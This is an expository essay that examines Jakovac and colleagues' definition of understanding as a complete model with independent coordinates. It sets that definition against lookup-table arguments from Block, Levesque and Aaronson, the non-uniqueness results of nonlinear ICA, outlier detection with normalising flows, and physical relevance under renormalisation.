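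*Time series analysis with dynamic law exploration* (Jakovac, 2021) argues that people recognise a class by many separate features rather than by a single probability, and rule the class out if a characteristic feature is missing or a contradictory one is present. For example, an animal with hooves is not a cat, even if it has whiskers like a cat's. A classifier that combines all the evidence into one score may still classify the animal as a cat because of its whiskers.

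The other reason for using a bijection is that it keeps all the information in the input and only changes its form. *A Note on Representational Understanding* (Jakovac and Telcs, 2022) accordingly describes understanding as a rearrangement of known facts rather than a compression of data. A classifier that turns a million pixels into the word "cat" discards nearly all the information, so nobody could recover the picture from the label. Keeping all the information is no achievement in itself, since the original pixels also contain it. But the definition is meant to cover sorting pictures, producing new ones and restoring old ones, and a system that had kept only the label could not do the last two.

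### Finding coordinates for the three-bit set

In the set C = {001, 010, 100, 111}, the bits look random singly and in pairs, as the first section showed. The pattern appears only in all three bits together, where 111 has probability 1/4 instead of 1/8. A system that had perfectly learned only the statistics of single bits and pairs could not tell C from the full set of eight strings.

The parity of a string is 1 if its number of 1s is odd, as it is for every member of C, and 0 if it is even. Suppose we keep the first two bits as coordinates and replace the third with the parity of all three:

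| String | First bit | Second bit | Parity | In C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 010 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 011 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 101 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

Each string still has its own combination of values, because the first two bits and the parity determine the original third bit. Within C, the parity is always 1, and the first two bits take each of the values 00, 01, 10 and 11 exactly once, so they are independent. The connection among the three original bits is now expressed by the fixed value of one coordinate, the parity.

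Biró and Jakovac (2022), in *Entropy of Artificial Intelligence*, arrive at the same coordinates in a different order. They call the members of C "cats" and number them from 00 to 11, then number the other four strings the same way. They put an extra bit in front of each number, which is 1 for cats and 0 for the rest.

### Complete models

These coordinates are what Jakovac and colleagues call a complete model of C. A coordinate system is a complete model of C if, over C,

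1. its coordinates are independent, and
2. each coordinate either has a fixed value or takes every possible value equally often.

To understand C is to be able to provide a complete model of it.

When the coordinates are bits, the second condition follows from the first. All members of C have the same probability, but if a bit independent of the rest were 1 in three quarters of them, a member with a 1 in that place would be three times as probable as the member that differs from it only there. So an independent bit that is not fixed must be 1 in exactly half of the members.

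A complete model is rarely the only one. In the example, we could replace the second bit with a coordinate that is 1 when the first two bits differ, and the model would still be complete. But most coordinate systems do not give a complete model. Biró and Jakovac count 70 ways in which a coordinate system can place the four cats among the eight possible strings of values. Only 6 of these give a complete model, because the fixed coordinate can be in any of three places and can be 0 or 1. By their general formula, four strings can be placed among the sixteen strings of four bits in 1,820 ways, of which 24 give a complete model, so the proportion falls from about 9% to just over 1%.

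Usually there are several classes to understand at once, such as cats, dogs and horses. Let C₁, C₂ and so on be subsets of X with no members in common, and let C be their union. A common complete model is a single coordinate system that meets both conditions over each of the subsets and also over C. Its coordinates then fall into three groups:

- An *overall relevant* coordinate has the same value for every member of C.
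- A *partly relevant* coordinate has a fixed value within at least one of the subsets, although it varies over C as a whole.
- An *irrelevant* coordinate takes every value equally often within every subset.

The terms "relevant" and "irrelevant" can mislead, because the irrelevant coordinates contain everything that distinguishes one cat picture from another. Jakovac's 2021 paper gives an example of each. All carnivores in the zoological sense have carnassial teeth, which are shaped for shearing meat, so having them is a relevant feature of the set. Being called Betty is an irrelevant feature of a group of friends, but if only one of them has that name, it is the most useful thing to mention when asking someone to phone her. Later papers use the clearer terms "selective" or "separation" coordinates for the relevant ones and "descriptive" coordinates for the irrelevant ones.

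### Why a complete model always exists

Jakovac and colleagues prove that every collection of non-overlapping subsets has a common complete model, and their proof shows how to construct one. In the simplest case, the sizes of X, of each subset and of the union of the subsets are all powers of 2. They list the members of the largest subset first, then those of the next largest, and so on, followed by everything in X that belongs to no subset. They then number the list from zero in binary, and the digits of each input's position are its coordinates.

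Their example has X as the sixteen strings of four bits, with

C₁ = {0010, 0101, 1000, 1100}, C₂ = {0110, 1111}, C₃ = {0111, 1001}.

The list begins like this:

| Position | String | Subset |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0010 | C₁ |
| 0001 | 0101 | C₁ |
| 0010 | 1000 | C₁ |
| 0011 | 1100 | C₁ |
| 0100 | 0110 | C₂ |
| 0101 | 1111 | C₂ |
| 0110 | 0111 | C₃ |
| 0111 | 1001 | C₃ |
| 1000 to 1111 | the other eight strings | none |

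(The paper prints 1011 as the seventh string, but this must be a slip, because 1011 is in none of the subsets and C₃ requires 0111.)

All positions in C₁ begin with 00, and their last two digits take every combination. Those in C₂ begin with 010 and those in C₃ with 011, and in both subsets the last digit takes each value once. Together, the three subsets occupy all the positions that begin with 0. The first coordinate is therefore overall relevant, the second and third are partly relevant, and the fourth is irrelevant.

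This works because the subsets are placed in order of size, largest first. All the sizes are powers of 2, so the number of places taken before a subset with 2ⁿ members is a multiple of 2ⁿ. For C₃, which has two members, six places are taken, or three times its size. The leading digits of its positions are therefore 011, which is three in binary, and only the last digit changes. If we put C₂ first instead, C₁ would occupy the positions 0010, 0011, 0100 and 0101. The second and third digits would then always be opposites, so they would not be independent, and the model would fail.

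The argument holds regardless of which strings are in the subsets, so it applies to pictures chosen at random as well as to pictures of cats. This raises the question of whether someone who had only the list would understand anything.

### What a complete model makes possible

Jakovac and colleagues defend their definition by showing that anyone with a common complete model can do the standard machine learning tasks by reading or setting a few coordinates. The four-bit example shows how.

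**Classification** is deciding which subset an input belongs to. For example, the string 0110 has coordinates 0100. The first coordinate is 0, as it is for every member of the union. The next two are 10, and only C₂ has these values, so the string belongs to C₂. The fourth coordinate is irrelevant in every subset, so it doesn't affect the classification.

**Outlier detection** is recognising that an input belongs to none of the classes. Any string outside the union, such as 1011, has 1 as its first coordinate, so checking that coordinate is enough. A classifier that can only divide its probability between "pedestrian" and "vehicle" cannot report that an input is neither. Biró and Jakovac give the example of a self-driving car that must avoid a person pushing a bicycle, who fits neither class. They want a system that detects such inputs and switches to a safe procedure. Ordinary classifiers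 can do something similar by rejecting inputs for which no label gets a high probability, but they can also give a high probability to the wrong label when an input is unfamiliar. The complete model cannot make this mistake, because constructing it required deciding, for every possible input, whether it is in the union.

**Regression** estimates the parameters of a function from noisy data. Suppose the data are points near a curve y = aeᵇˣ, and we want a and b. A computer stores both with finite precision, so there are finitely many pairs of values. For each pair, we define a class containing every set of data points for which that pair is the most probable source, given some model of the noise. Regression then becomes classification. If a can be 1 or 2 and b can be 0 or 1, there are four classes. Data with y = 2.1 at x = 0 and y = 5.3 at x = 1 would fall in the class a = 2, b = 1, whose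 curve passes through 2 and about 5.4. Two partly relevant bits are enough to identify the class. Assigning the sets of data points to classes still takes statistical work, which is done before the coordinates exist.

**Generation**, which the paper calls decoding, is producing a new member of a class. To get a member of C₁, set the first two coordinates to 00 and toss a coin for each of the other two. If the tosses give 01, the position is 0001 and the string is 0101. The result is always in C₁, and every member is equally likely. This works because the remaining coordinates are independent of each other. In the three-bit set, choosing the original bits independently gave a string outside the set half of the time.

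**Lossless compression** stores an input in fewer bits so that it can be recovered exactly. All members of C₁ have the same relevant coordinates, so we only need to store the irrelevant ones. The string 1000 is at position 0010, so we store the position's last two bits, 10. To recover the string, we put 00 back in front and look up position 0010. This works only if we know that the string is in C₁. If we did the same with 0110, a member of C₂ at position 0100, we would store 00 and get back the wrong string, 0010.

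A network that has learned only to label cats and dogs can do the first of these tasks and, if it is well calibrated, part of the second. In 2020, developers usually built separate systems to classify, generate and compress images. The definition implies that a system that understood its subject would need only one set of coordinates for all three jobs.

### Sets of other sizes, and continuous quantities

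If k bits vary freely, they form 2ᵏ combinations, so a set whose size is not a power of 2 cannot have a complete model in bits. Jakovac and colleagues avoid this problem by adding dummy elements until all the sizes are powers of 2.

Adding one dummy to the set of three strings with exactly one 1 (001, 010 and 100) gives it four members. X now has nine members, so it needs seven more dummies to reach sixteen, and each input gets four coordinates instead of three. The four-member set occupies positions 0000 to 0011. Generating a member means setting the first two coordinates to 00 and tossing a coin for each of the other two. A quarter of the time the result is the dummy, which means discarding it and tossing again. The three real strings remain equally likely. Rounding a set's size up to the next power of 2 always less than doubles it, so more than half of the attempts succeed, and compression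 uses less than one extra bit per input.

In practice, the physicists expect people to skip the dummies and accept a few coordinates that are neither relevant nor irrelevant. If we number the three strings 00, 01 and 10, the first digit is 1 in a third of cases, and the two digits are never both 1. This makes the mathematics slightly inexact, but a few such bits hardly matter among a million.

Physical measurements usually come as decimal numbers rather than bits. A group of bits can be read as the digits of a number between 0 and 1, so that 101 becomes ½ + ⅛ = 0.625. This number is the same for every input in the set if all the bits are relevant, and is spread evenly between 0 and 1 if they are all irrelevant. For evenly spaced points on a circle, the distance from the centre is fixed, and the direction, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is spread evenly. One drawback the paper mentions is that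 a continuous system may break down at some inputs. For example, the centre of the circle has no direction, so these coordinates do not identify it properly. Since computers store all numbers as bits, the physicists regard the continuous version as an approximation to the discrete one.

### Measuring how close a description is

By this definition, a coordinate system either is a complete model or is not. That leaves no room for partial understanding, and it gives a learning system nothing to improve step by step. Biró and Jakovac therefore proposed a measure of how far a description is from complete, which they call representation entropy. If pᵢ is the proportion of members of C for which the ith bit is 1, the representation entropy is

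S = −Σ [pᵢ log₂ pᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) log₂ (1 − pᵢ)],

where the sum runs over all the bits. A bit that is 1 half of the time contributes 1, and a fixed bit contributes 0. This adds up the information in the bits as though they were independent. If they are not, the sum counts some information more than once and comes out too high.

In the three-bit set's original form, each bit is 1 half of the time, so S = 3. With the parity as a coordinate, S = 2, which is the lowest possible value because telling four things apart takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In *A Note on Representational Understanding*, Jakovac and Telcs prove that a coordinate system reaches the minimum exactly when its coordinates are independent. A second example, from Jakovac's 2022 slides, uses pictures of two by two pixels and the set {0001, 0110, 1010, 1011}. The pixels give S = 3.62, and a complete model again gives 2. The S values of the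 two sets are not directly comparable, because their strings have different lengths. Within a single set, a lower value means a better description.

The measure needs no labels. Biró and Jakovac imagine a car with a camera that records ordinary driving while a network adjusts its coordinates to lower S. Once some coordinates are nearly constant over normal views, a view that changes them counts as abnormal, even if nobody has specified what can go wrong. But minimizing S is only safe if the network stays reversible, because a network that gave every input the same output would have S = 0 and would have learned nothing. Jakovac and Telcs add two penalties to S, one for members of the set that the coordinates wrongly exclude and one for non-members that they wrongly admit. The second would penalize the constant network, if there are non-members to test it on.

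How many examples a learner needs depends on the coordinates it already has. Jakovac and Telcs (2025), in *Representation and Abstraction*, calculate that with the right coordinates, a small sample is enough to identify the relevant ones. An irrelevant bit has only a 1 in 2ᴷ chance of being 1 in all of K random examples, which for 20 examples is about one in a million. The hard part is finding the right coordinates. In the three-bit set, the learner has to think of parity, because none of the original bits is constant and a learner that looked only for constant bits would find nothing even after seeing the whole set.

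### How the definition has changed

The later papers relax the requirement that nothing be lost. *Representation and Abstraction* defines a relevant feature as any yes-or-no property that every member of the set has, as every cat has a spine. Someone who only wants to recognise cats may drop the irrelevant features, and Jakovac and Telcs base their account of abstraction on this reduction. The features that remain are enough to classify a picture but not to restore it. The 2020 definition is stricter because it requires a full set of coordinates whatever the task.

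Jakovac and Telcs (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Cognitive Representation and Problem Solving*, start from partitions instead of coordinates. A partition divides a set into parts that do not overlap. They call it a context, because it fixes which distinctions can be made in stating a problem. Several partitions can be combined by taking every overlap between their parts. For example, dividing the eight three-bit strings by first bit, by second bit and by parity gives two parts of four strings each time, and the overlaps are the eight single strings. Together, the three divisions therefore identify each string, just as the three coordinates do. But the new framework does not require the divisions to be independent or their parts to be equal in size, and the uniform probability over inputs is no longer part of the basic definition. Jakovac and Telcs now judge a description by whether it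 lets a simple, fixed problem-solver find a solution. For instance, a program that checks whether a sequence contains the same symbol twice can ignore the order of the symbols. If it sorts them first, any repeated symbols end up next to each other, and it only has to compare neighbours.

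## Whether a plain list would count as understanding

By the definition that Jakovac and colleagues gave in 2020, anyone who has a numbered list of a set's members understands the set, because the list provides a complete model of it. But the list is a lookup table, and finding a picture in it is only recall. Chen and colleagues expect an account of understanding to explain what, if anything, a lookup table lacks, and the 2020 definition, as it stands, implies that it lacks nothing.

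### How easily a complete model comes

Someone who numbered the eight three-bit strings at random would have about a 9% chance of understanding the set C = {001, 010, 100, 111}. Of the 70 groups of positions that its four members could occupy, 6 give a complete model. The members can fill each of these groups in 4! = 24 orders, and the other four strings can fill the remaining positions in 24 orders, so there are 6 × 24 × 24 = 3,456 complete models among the 40,320 coordinate systems, or 3 in 35.

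The count is the same for all 70 sets of four strings. Every string in C has an odd number of 1s. The strings in a randomly chosen set may share no property that simple, but the definition treats both sets the same way.

A defender of the definition could accept that a plain list counts as understanding when the set is chosen at random. If the only thing to know about a set is which things are in it, a person with the list knows everything about it. This defense does not work for cat pictures, because the definition counts a numbered list of them all as equal to coordinates for fur, posture and lighting, and most people would say that only the coordinates involve understanding.

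### What it takes to provide a model

The natural reply is that "providing" a model should mean being able to compute it with limited memory and time. A program can find the parity of a 300-bit string in 299 steps by going through the bits and switching between 0 and 1. A list of all the strings would need 2³⁰⁰ entries, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Almost any limit would therefore exclude the list but allow the program.

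Jakovac and colleagues set no such limit. They come closest when they remark informally that we can check whether we understand a collection by seeing if we can do the usual AI tasks "easily", but their formal definition omits that word.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson shows why this matters with an example from number theory. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1, which has almost 13 million digits. The phrase "the first prime after that one" also describes exactly one number, and a simple program would eventually find it, but nobody would say that mathematicians knew this second prime. Aaronson's explanation is that they had a fast way to write out the digits of the first prime but no comparably fast way to find the second. Similarly, we can prove that the list of all cat pictures exists, but we cannot use it.

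Even a generous limit would change the definition a great deal. Jakovac and colleagues consider networks with about a million weights of up to 64 bits each, which allows 2^64,000,000 different networks. A colour picture of a million pixels has 24 million bits. Each coordinate system is a complete model of 3^24,000,000 sets, since each coordinate can be fixed at 0, fixed at 1 or left free. Together, these networks could therefore provide complete models of at most about 2^102,000,000 sets. There are 2^(2^24,000,000) sets of pictures, so nearly all of them would have no complete model among these networks. That seems right for sets chosen at random, and it makes it a real question whether the set of cat pictures is an exception.

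The limit would still have to specify which resources count, because a program can be short but slow, or fast but very large. Classifying a picture uses the map from pictures to coordinates, while generating one uses the map in reverse, and a map that is easy to compute in one direction may be hard to compute in the other. Measuring only the program's length leads to description length, the basis of a different definition of understanding.

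### A machine that stores every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used a lookup table to argue against the view that conversational intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says.

Block imagines a machine that stores every conversation that can be typed in an hour and in which one party's replies are sensible. There are only finitely many, so he supposes that a large team could compile them. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three, and so on. The machine always has a sensible reply, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good joke, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it. Similarly,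 a man could play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

If Block is right, no amount of good conversation guarantees intelligence, because intelligence also depends on how the machine produces its replies. This is a problem for any account that defines understanding purely in terms of abilities.

One objection is that the machine would be too large to build. Block estimates that an hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences of 20 words, with 10¹⁵ meaningful choices for each sentence, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. His reply works against a definition of intelligence, but not against someone who only treats good conversation as strong evidence of understanding in the actual world, where no such machine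 can exist.

Block also considers an amended definition, which requires the system to give sensible replies without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. This is close to the limit that the 2020 definition seems to need. One of his two main objections is that adopting it concedes his point, since it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. Jakovac and colleagues could accept that, because their definition was never only about behaviour. His other objection is more serious for them. If the system must avoid exponential growth entirely, people may fail too, since human thinking may use methods that work only because everyday problems are short. If it only has to postpone the growth for long enough, some cleverly shortened table might pass. Anyone setting a limit for pictures would have the same choice, between a rule about how the computing resources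 used may grow with the number of pixels and a fixed limit for pictures of one size. The fixed limit is easier to apply, but someone has to choose its value.

Others doubt that the machine is as unintelligent as it seems. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, estimates that the table would have about 10^17,500 entries and asks where they would come from. If human writers had composed them, the judge would be talking to the writers after a delay, and the machine should not be allowed in the test. But a program that accurately modelled a person's mind could pass through only finitely many states in an hour, so another program could work out all its possible replies in advance and store them. McDermott regards the resulting table as an optimised version of the original program, and he sees no good reason to deny that the table has beliefs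 if we were willing to say that the original had them.

One can reply that the reason is that the table's replies were worked out beforehand, so it only retrieves them, while the original program derives each reply from the conversation so far. Still, McDermott's argument shows that "it is only a table" does not settle the matter, because two identical tables could have very different origins. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, another reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. If so, the example would not count against ability-based accounts.

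### A room for adding numbers

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (Levesque, 2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque gives the size of the table much more weight than Block does. He is answering Searle's Chinese room argument. Nobody knows what the rule book in that room would contain, so Levesque replaces it with one for a simpler task. A person who cannot add receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers and must return their sum.

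Book A is a lookup table with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on through twenty levels. The person turns to the chapter given by the first number, the section given by the second, and so on, then copies out the sum printed at the end, so this person is not adding. But Book A needs 10²⁰⁰ entries. Even if the universe had 10¹⁰⁰ atoms, the figure Levesque uses, every atom would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the usual estimate is only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A partial table with 10²⁰ entries, about the most anyone could build at the time, would have only a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of covering a list drawn at random.

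Book B is the size of a pamphlet and contains a table of the sums of single digits, with instructions for going through the columns from right to left and carrying as needed. For 47, 38 and 26, the units make 21, so the person writes 1 and carries 2. The tens then make 11, giving 111. The person does not have to connect these steps with arithmetic or counting, but Levesque holds that anyone who memorises the book has learned to add.

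Levesque then makes the stored table larger. Book D works with two digits at a time and a 100-by-100 table. Book C uses a device that stores the sums of all 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers. He counts both as addition, because each breaks a long problem into smaller ones and combines the answers. Someone who used the same device only to add two ten-digit numbers would just be looking up the answer. The test is therefore whether the method extends to longer lists of numbers, not whether the system contains a table, since Book B contains one too. Books B, C and D can be extended with small changes, but Book A cannot.

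This is a good answer for anyone who judges understanding by what can exist. It also explains why generalisation is better evidence than a score on a fixed list of questions. But Levesque's conclusion that the sums cannot be faked rests partly on how he uses the word "addition". He argues that once a table is too large to store, the only alternative is to split the numbers up and combine partial answers, and he is willing to call any such procedure addition, however bizarre. A critic who thinks that adding requires knowing what numbers are will reject that use of the word.

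Levesque's step from sums to Chinese is also weaker than he suggests. He argues that conversation is even harder to fake because there are more possible messages. But his calculation about the partial table assumed that every list of numbers was equally likely, and people do not choose what to say at random. They ask many of the same questions, so a partial table could do far better in ordinary conversation than with sums. Levesque's argument applies with full force only if the examiner asks unusual questions.

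### Why a program's size might matter

Aaronson argues that if a judge and a machine never exchange more than 10²⁰ bits, a finite table could store a reply to every possible history of their conversation, so a computer could in principle pass the test. A sceptic therefore has to claim that any program that passed would, like the table, need resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Aaronson knows of no good evidence for this claim, and he thinks that even if it were true, mathematicians would have little hope of proving it with the methods they had when he wrote.

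This also suggests a reply to Searle that Aaronson attributes to earlier critics. We find it easy to deny that the man's rule book produces understanding if we imagine it as an enormous table. If we instead imagine a compact, fast program that converses just as well, we have to explain how it can be so small, and the obvious explanation is that it represents concepts and can reason and learn. On this view, two programs that give identical replies could differ in understanding because one is exponentially larger.

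Aaronson finds this idea very interesting but does not endorse it. He claims only that anyone who says machines cannot pass the test has to discuss the resources they would need. One objection to the stronger claim is that size is only a sign of understanding. A small program may need to contain something like concepts in order to work, but then the concepts are what matter, and a large program could contain them too. Another objection is that exponential growth is a property of a method applied to longer and longer conversations. For a conversation of any given length, a program has a particular size.

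The modest claim is enough for the 2020 definition. The definition can leave open what understanding consists in and still require a complete model to be small enough to use.

### Why independent coordinates are not unique

Even if a limit on resources excludes long lists, it may allow many compact coordinate systems that describe the same set in quite different ways. Combining a complete model's irrelevant coordinates with one another gives further complete models, as the three-bit set showed. Statisticians had already studied how much freedom this leaves, under the name independent component analysis (ICA).

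In independent component analysis (ICA), a few independent sources combine to produce the data, and the aim is to recover the sources from the data alone. If s is the list of sources and x the list of measurements, then x = f(s). When f is linear, each measurement is a weighted sum of the sources, as when several microphones pick up several speakers at different volumes. The sources can then be recovered, apart from their order and scale, as long as they do not follow the normal distribution. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable if different parameter values always give different distributions of data. Their example is a simulated coin that draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and shows heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only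 on μ/σ. It is 69% both when μ = 1 and σ = 2 and when μ = 2 and σ = 4, so no number of tosses can distinguish the two cases.

When f can be any smooth reversible function, the problem is much worse. In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, which appeared in 1998 with a fuller journal version the next year, Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved that there are then always infinitely many solutions, and that they differ in more than order and scale. Their construction takes any two quantities x₁ and x₂ and replaces the second with something independent of the first. One way to do this is

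g(x₁, x₂) = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

Suppose x₁ is a person's height and x₂ is their weight. Then g is the share of people of the same height who weigh no more than this person. It is spread evenly between 0 and 1 among people 160 cm tall, and also among people 190 cm tall, so g is independent of height. If we also replace height with its rank in the whole population, both coordinates are evenly spread and independent, as the continuous version of a complete model requires.

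But we could equally have started with weight and ranked people by height among those of the same weight. This gives a second pair of independent coordinates that also meets the definition. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) points out that independence alone would let us treat any measured quantity as one of the sources, which is absurd.

The two pairs are equally good for storing data or generating realistic combinations of height and weight, but they differ on what-if questions. If an adult gains 10 kg, her height stays the same, so only one coordinate in the first pair changes. In the second pair, both change, because her weight rank goes up and her height rank among people of her new weight goes down. The first pair separates things that can change separately in reality, but we can't learn this from the distribution of heights and weights.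 The lack of uniqueness is therefore a serious problem if understanding requires a grasp of causes, but harmless if understanding consists in doing the tasks that Jakovac and colleagues list.

Machine learning researchers met the same problem when they tried to train networks to find "disentangled" coordinates, in which changing one factor in the world, such as an object's colour, changes only one coordinate. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that this is impossible in general without labels or further assumptions. For any two or more independent factors with a joint density, infinitely many reversible functions leave the joint distribution unchanged but make every new coordinate depend on every factor. If the factors z₁ and z₂ are independent and standard normal, one such function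 is a 45° rotation, which gives the coordinates (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. These are also independent and standard normal, but changing either original factor changes both new coordinates. The theorem also covers uniformly distributed factors, for which a rotation would not work.

Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. Most of the methods made the coordinates uncorrelated when these were sampled as training required, but this did not reliably disentangle them. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to identify the good models without labels. They also did not find that disentangled coordinates reduced the number of examples needed to learn later tasks.

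The theorem covers arbitrary data, but *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that real data may have structure that leads some models to the right factors. Later work on ICA has tried to identify what kind of structure is enough.

One kind is change over time. If each source varies in its own way from one part of a recording to the next, a network that learns to tell which part a given moment comes from has to find the sources. Another is an extra observed quantity, such as a class label. The sources must be independent of one another once its value is known. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that either kind can make the sources identifiable. But the label has to take many different values, which *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) notes can be hard to obtain. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022)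 does without a label by restricting how the sources combine, for instance by assuming that each measurement depends on only a few sources.

The 2020 definition already has something like a label, since a common complete model covers several classes at once, but this label does not help determine the irrelevant coordinates. The proofs require the distribution of each source to change with the label. An irrelevant coordinate is by definition spread evenly within every class, so its distribution is the same whether a picture shows a cat or a dog. To determine the irrelevant coordinates, the definition would need a further condition, such as one about how pictures change over time.

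### Normalising flows and unfamiliar pictures

Engineers have built networks that come close to meeting the definition. A normalising flow is a neural network that uses reversible layers to turn data into independent coordinates. A simple layer splits its input into two parts, a and b. It keeps a unchanged and replaces b with b + m(a), where m can be any network. Subtracting m(a) undoes the step. Training adjusts many such layers until the coordinates of the training pictures resemble independent draws from a normal distribution. Replacing each coordinate with its rank would spread the values evenly, so these coordinates differ from a complete model's irrelevant coordinates only in scale.

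A flow also assigns each picture a likelihood, or more exactly a probability density:

p(x) = p(z) × |det(∂z/∂x)|.

Here z is the picture's coordinates, and the second factor corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around x. For a single quantity with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, the flow could be z = (x − 10)/2, and the correction factor would be ½. Using the density to detect outliers seemed natural, on the assumption that unfamiliar pictures would get low values.

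In 2019 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported that this can fail badly. They trained a flow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and found that it assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to those of animals and vehicles. This happened partly because the pixels in the house numbers have a similar average but vary less, so these pictures lie near the middle of the range the flow has learned.

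Polina Kirichenko and colleagues gave a fuller explanation in 2020, when they found that flows mainly learn how neighbouring pixels relate, and that these relations are much the same in all natural pictures. A network can predict a pixel from its neighbours without representing whether they belong to a cat or a house number. Kirichenko and colleagues got better results by changing the layers to make such prediction harder, and by training flows on features extracted by another network. The second change makes the detector depend on coordinates that came from the other network rather than from the flow.

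These experiments used networks that are several years old, but some of the problem does not depend on the network's quality. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. If the coordinates are independent and normal, the density p(z) is highest where all of them are zero, but almost no pictures lie near that point. A picture can therefore get a high density by being much closer to the average than a typical picture is.

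The density also depends on the units we use to describe the data. Suppose a quantity x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x, so that 0.8 has four times the density of 0.2. If we record x⁴ instead, the density becomes 1/(2x²), and x = 0.2 now has sixteen times the density of x = 0.8. The cases are just as common as before, but a detector that looks for low densities would now be more likely to flag x = 0.8 than x = 0.2.

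A complete model detects outliers by its fixed coordinates instead of by densities, and this method can't fail in the exact finite case. This would hold even for a system that had seen only members of the set, provided it had seen all of them, because the members fill every position that has those fixed values.

No real system has seen every combination of the free bits. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures are too few to show all 65,536 combinations of even 16 bits. A coordinate that is constant over the training pictures may vary among cats outside the collection, and pictures of other things may share its value. The flows show that a network can be far from a complete model even when it is reversible and its coordinates look independent on the pictures it has seen. They therefore do not refute the claim that a complete model would recognise every outlier.

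## Which quantities matter: science compared with pattern recognition

In the examples so far, the sets of strings or pictures were already given. Scientists more often start from a measurement, and Jakovac and colleagues extend their definition to science by using the measurement to define the sets. X now contains all possible states of the world, and states that give the same result go into the same subset. Understanding a phenomenon means having a common complete model of these subsets, which should show which few quantities determine the result.

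### A ball on a slope

In their example, a ball comes down a slope and hits a second ball, which then runs off the edge of a table. The measurement is the time Δt between the collision and the fall:

Δt = s/(2√(2gh)) × (1 + m₂/m₁).

Here h is the height of the slope, s is the distance from the collision to the edge, and m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the first and second balls. The first ball arrives at speed √(2gh). If the collision is elastic, meaning no kinetic energy is lost, the second ball leaves at 2m₁/(m₁ + m₂) times that speed, and dividing s by the second ball's speed gives the formula. With h = 0.2 m, s = 0.5 m and equal masses, the time is about 0.25 seconds. If the second ball is twice as heavy as the first, the time is 0.38 seconds.

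All the experiments have a slope and solid balls, so these features are overall relevant. The balls' colour and the experimenter's identity are irrelevant. The physicists class the height, the distance and the masses as partly relevant, because each is fixed within any one experiment but changing it changes the result.

This is looser than their own definition. A slope of 0.8 m and a distance of 1 m also give 0.25 seconds, so the two experiments belong to the same subset despite their different heights and distances. Only the combination on the right of the formula is constant within the subset, and that combination is Δt. Strictly, then, the definition requires only the result as a coordinate, while the scientific achievement is knowing how to calculate it from quantities that can be measured beforehand. Jakovac and colleagues come closer to this when they describe laws as relations between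 redundant quantities. Someone who records force, mass and acceleration records one more number than necessary, because F = ma gives the third from the other two, much as any two bits of the three-bit set determined the last.

The formula also holds only if the first ball slides without friction, although the paper describes it as rolling. A solid ball that rolls puts two sevenths of its energy into spin, so it arrives more slowly. Assuming no friction after the collision, the time becomes about 0.30 seconds, or about 0.33 seconds for a thin hollow ball. At a given mass, whether the ball is hollow affects its motion only if it rolls.

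### Blurring the measurement

Sorting experiments by their results is problematic because almost everything affects a measurement a little. With perfect precision, no two experiments would agree, so each subset would have one member and every detail would count as relevant.

The remedy is to limit the precision. Gravity is slightly stronger at the poles than at the equator, so the ball's time is 0.2522 seconds at the poles and 0.2528 at the equator. Latitude is irrelevant to the nearest hundredth of a second, where both times are 0.25, but it matters to the nearest thousandth, where they are 0.252 and 0.253. As the precision falls, the subsets grow and more quantities become irrelevant, until at zero precision there is a single set and no quantity is relevant. The precision at which a quantity stops mattering can therefore measure its relevance.

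Another way to limit precision is to average over a region before measuring. Suppose each pixel of a grey photograph has an independent random error of about 8 units. If we replace each block of four pixels with its average, the picture's overall brightness stays the same but the error falls to about 4. Doing this twice more reduces the error to about 1. Physicists use a systematic version of this procedure, called renormalisation, in which they blur a system in steps and work out how its description has to change at each one.

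They usually apply it to the energy, written as a sum of measurable quantities, each multiplied by a number called a coupling. In the kinetic energy p²/2m, for example, the quantity is the squared momentum p² and the coupling is 1/2m. Blurring removes small-scale fluctuations from the description, so the couplings must change to make up for their effects. If the blur covers a distance of 1/k, a smaller k means a coarser view, and the couplings follow the flow equation

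dgₐ/dk = βₐ(k, g).

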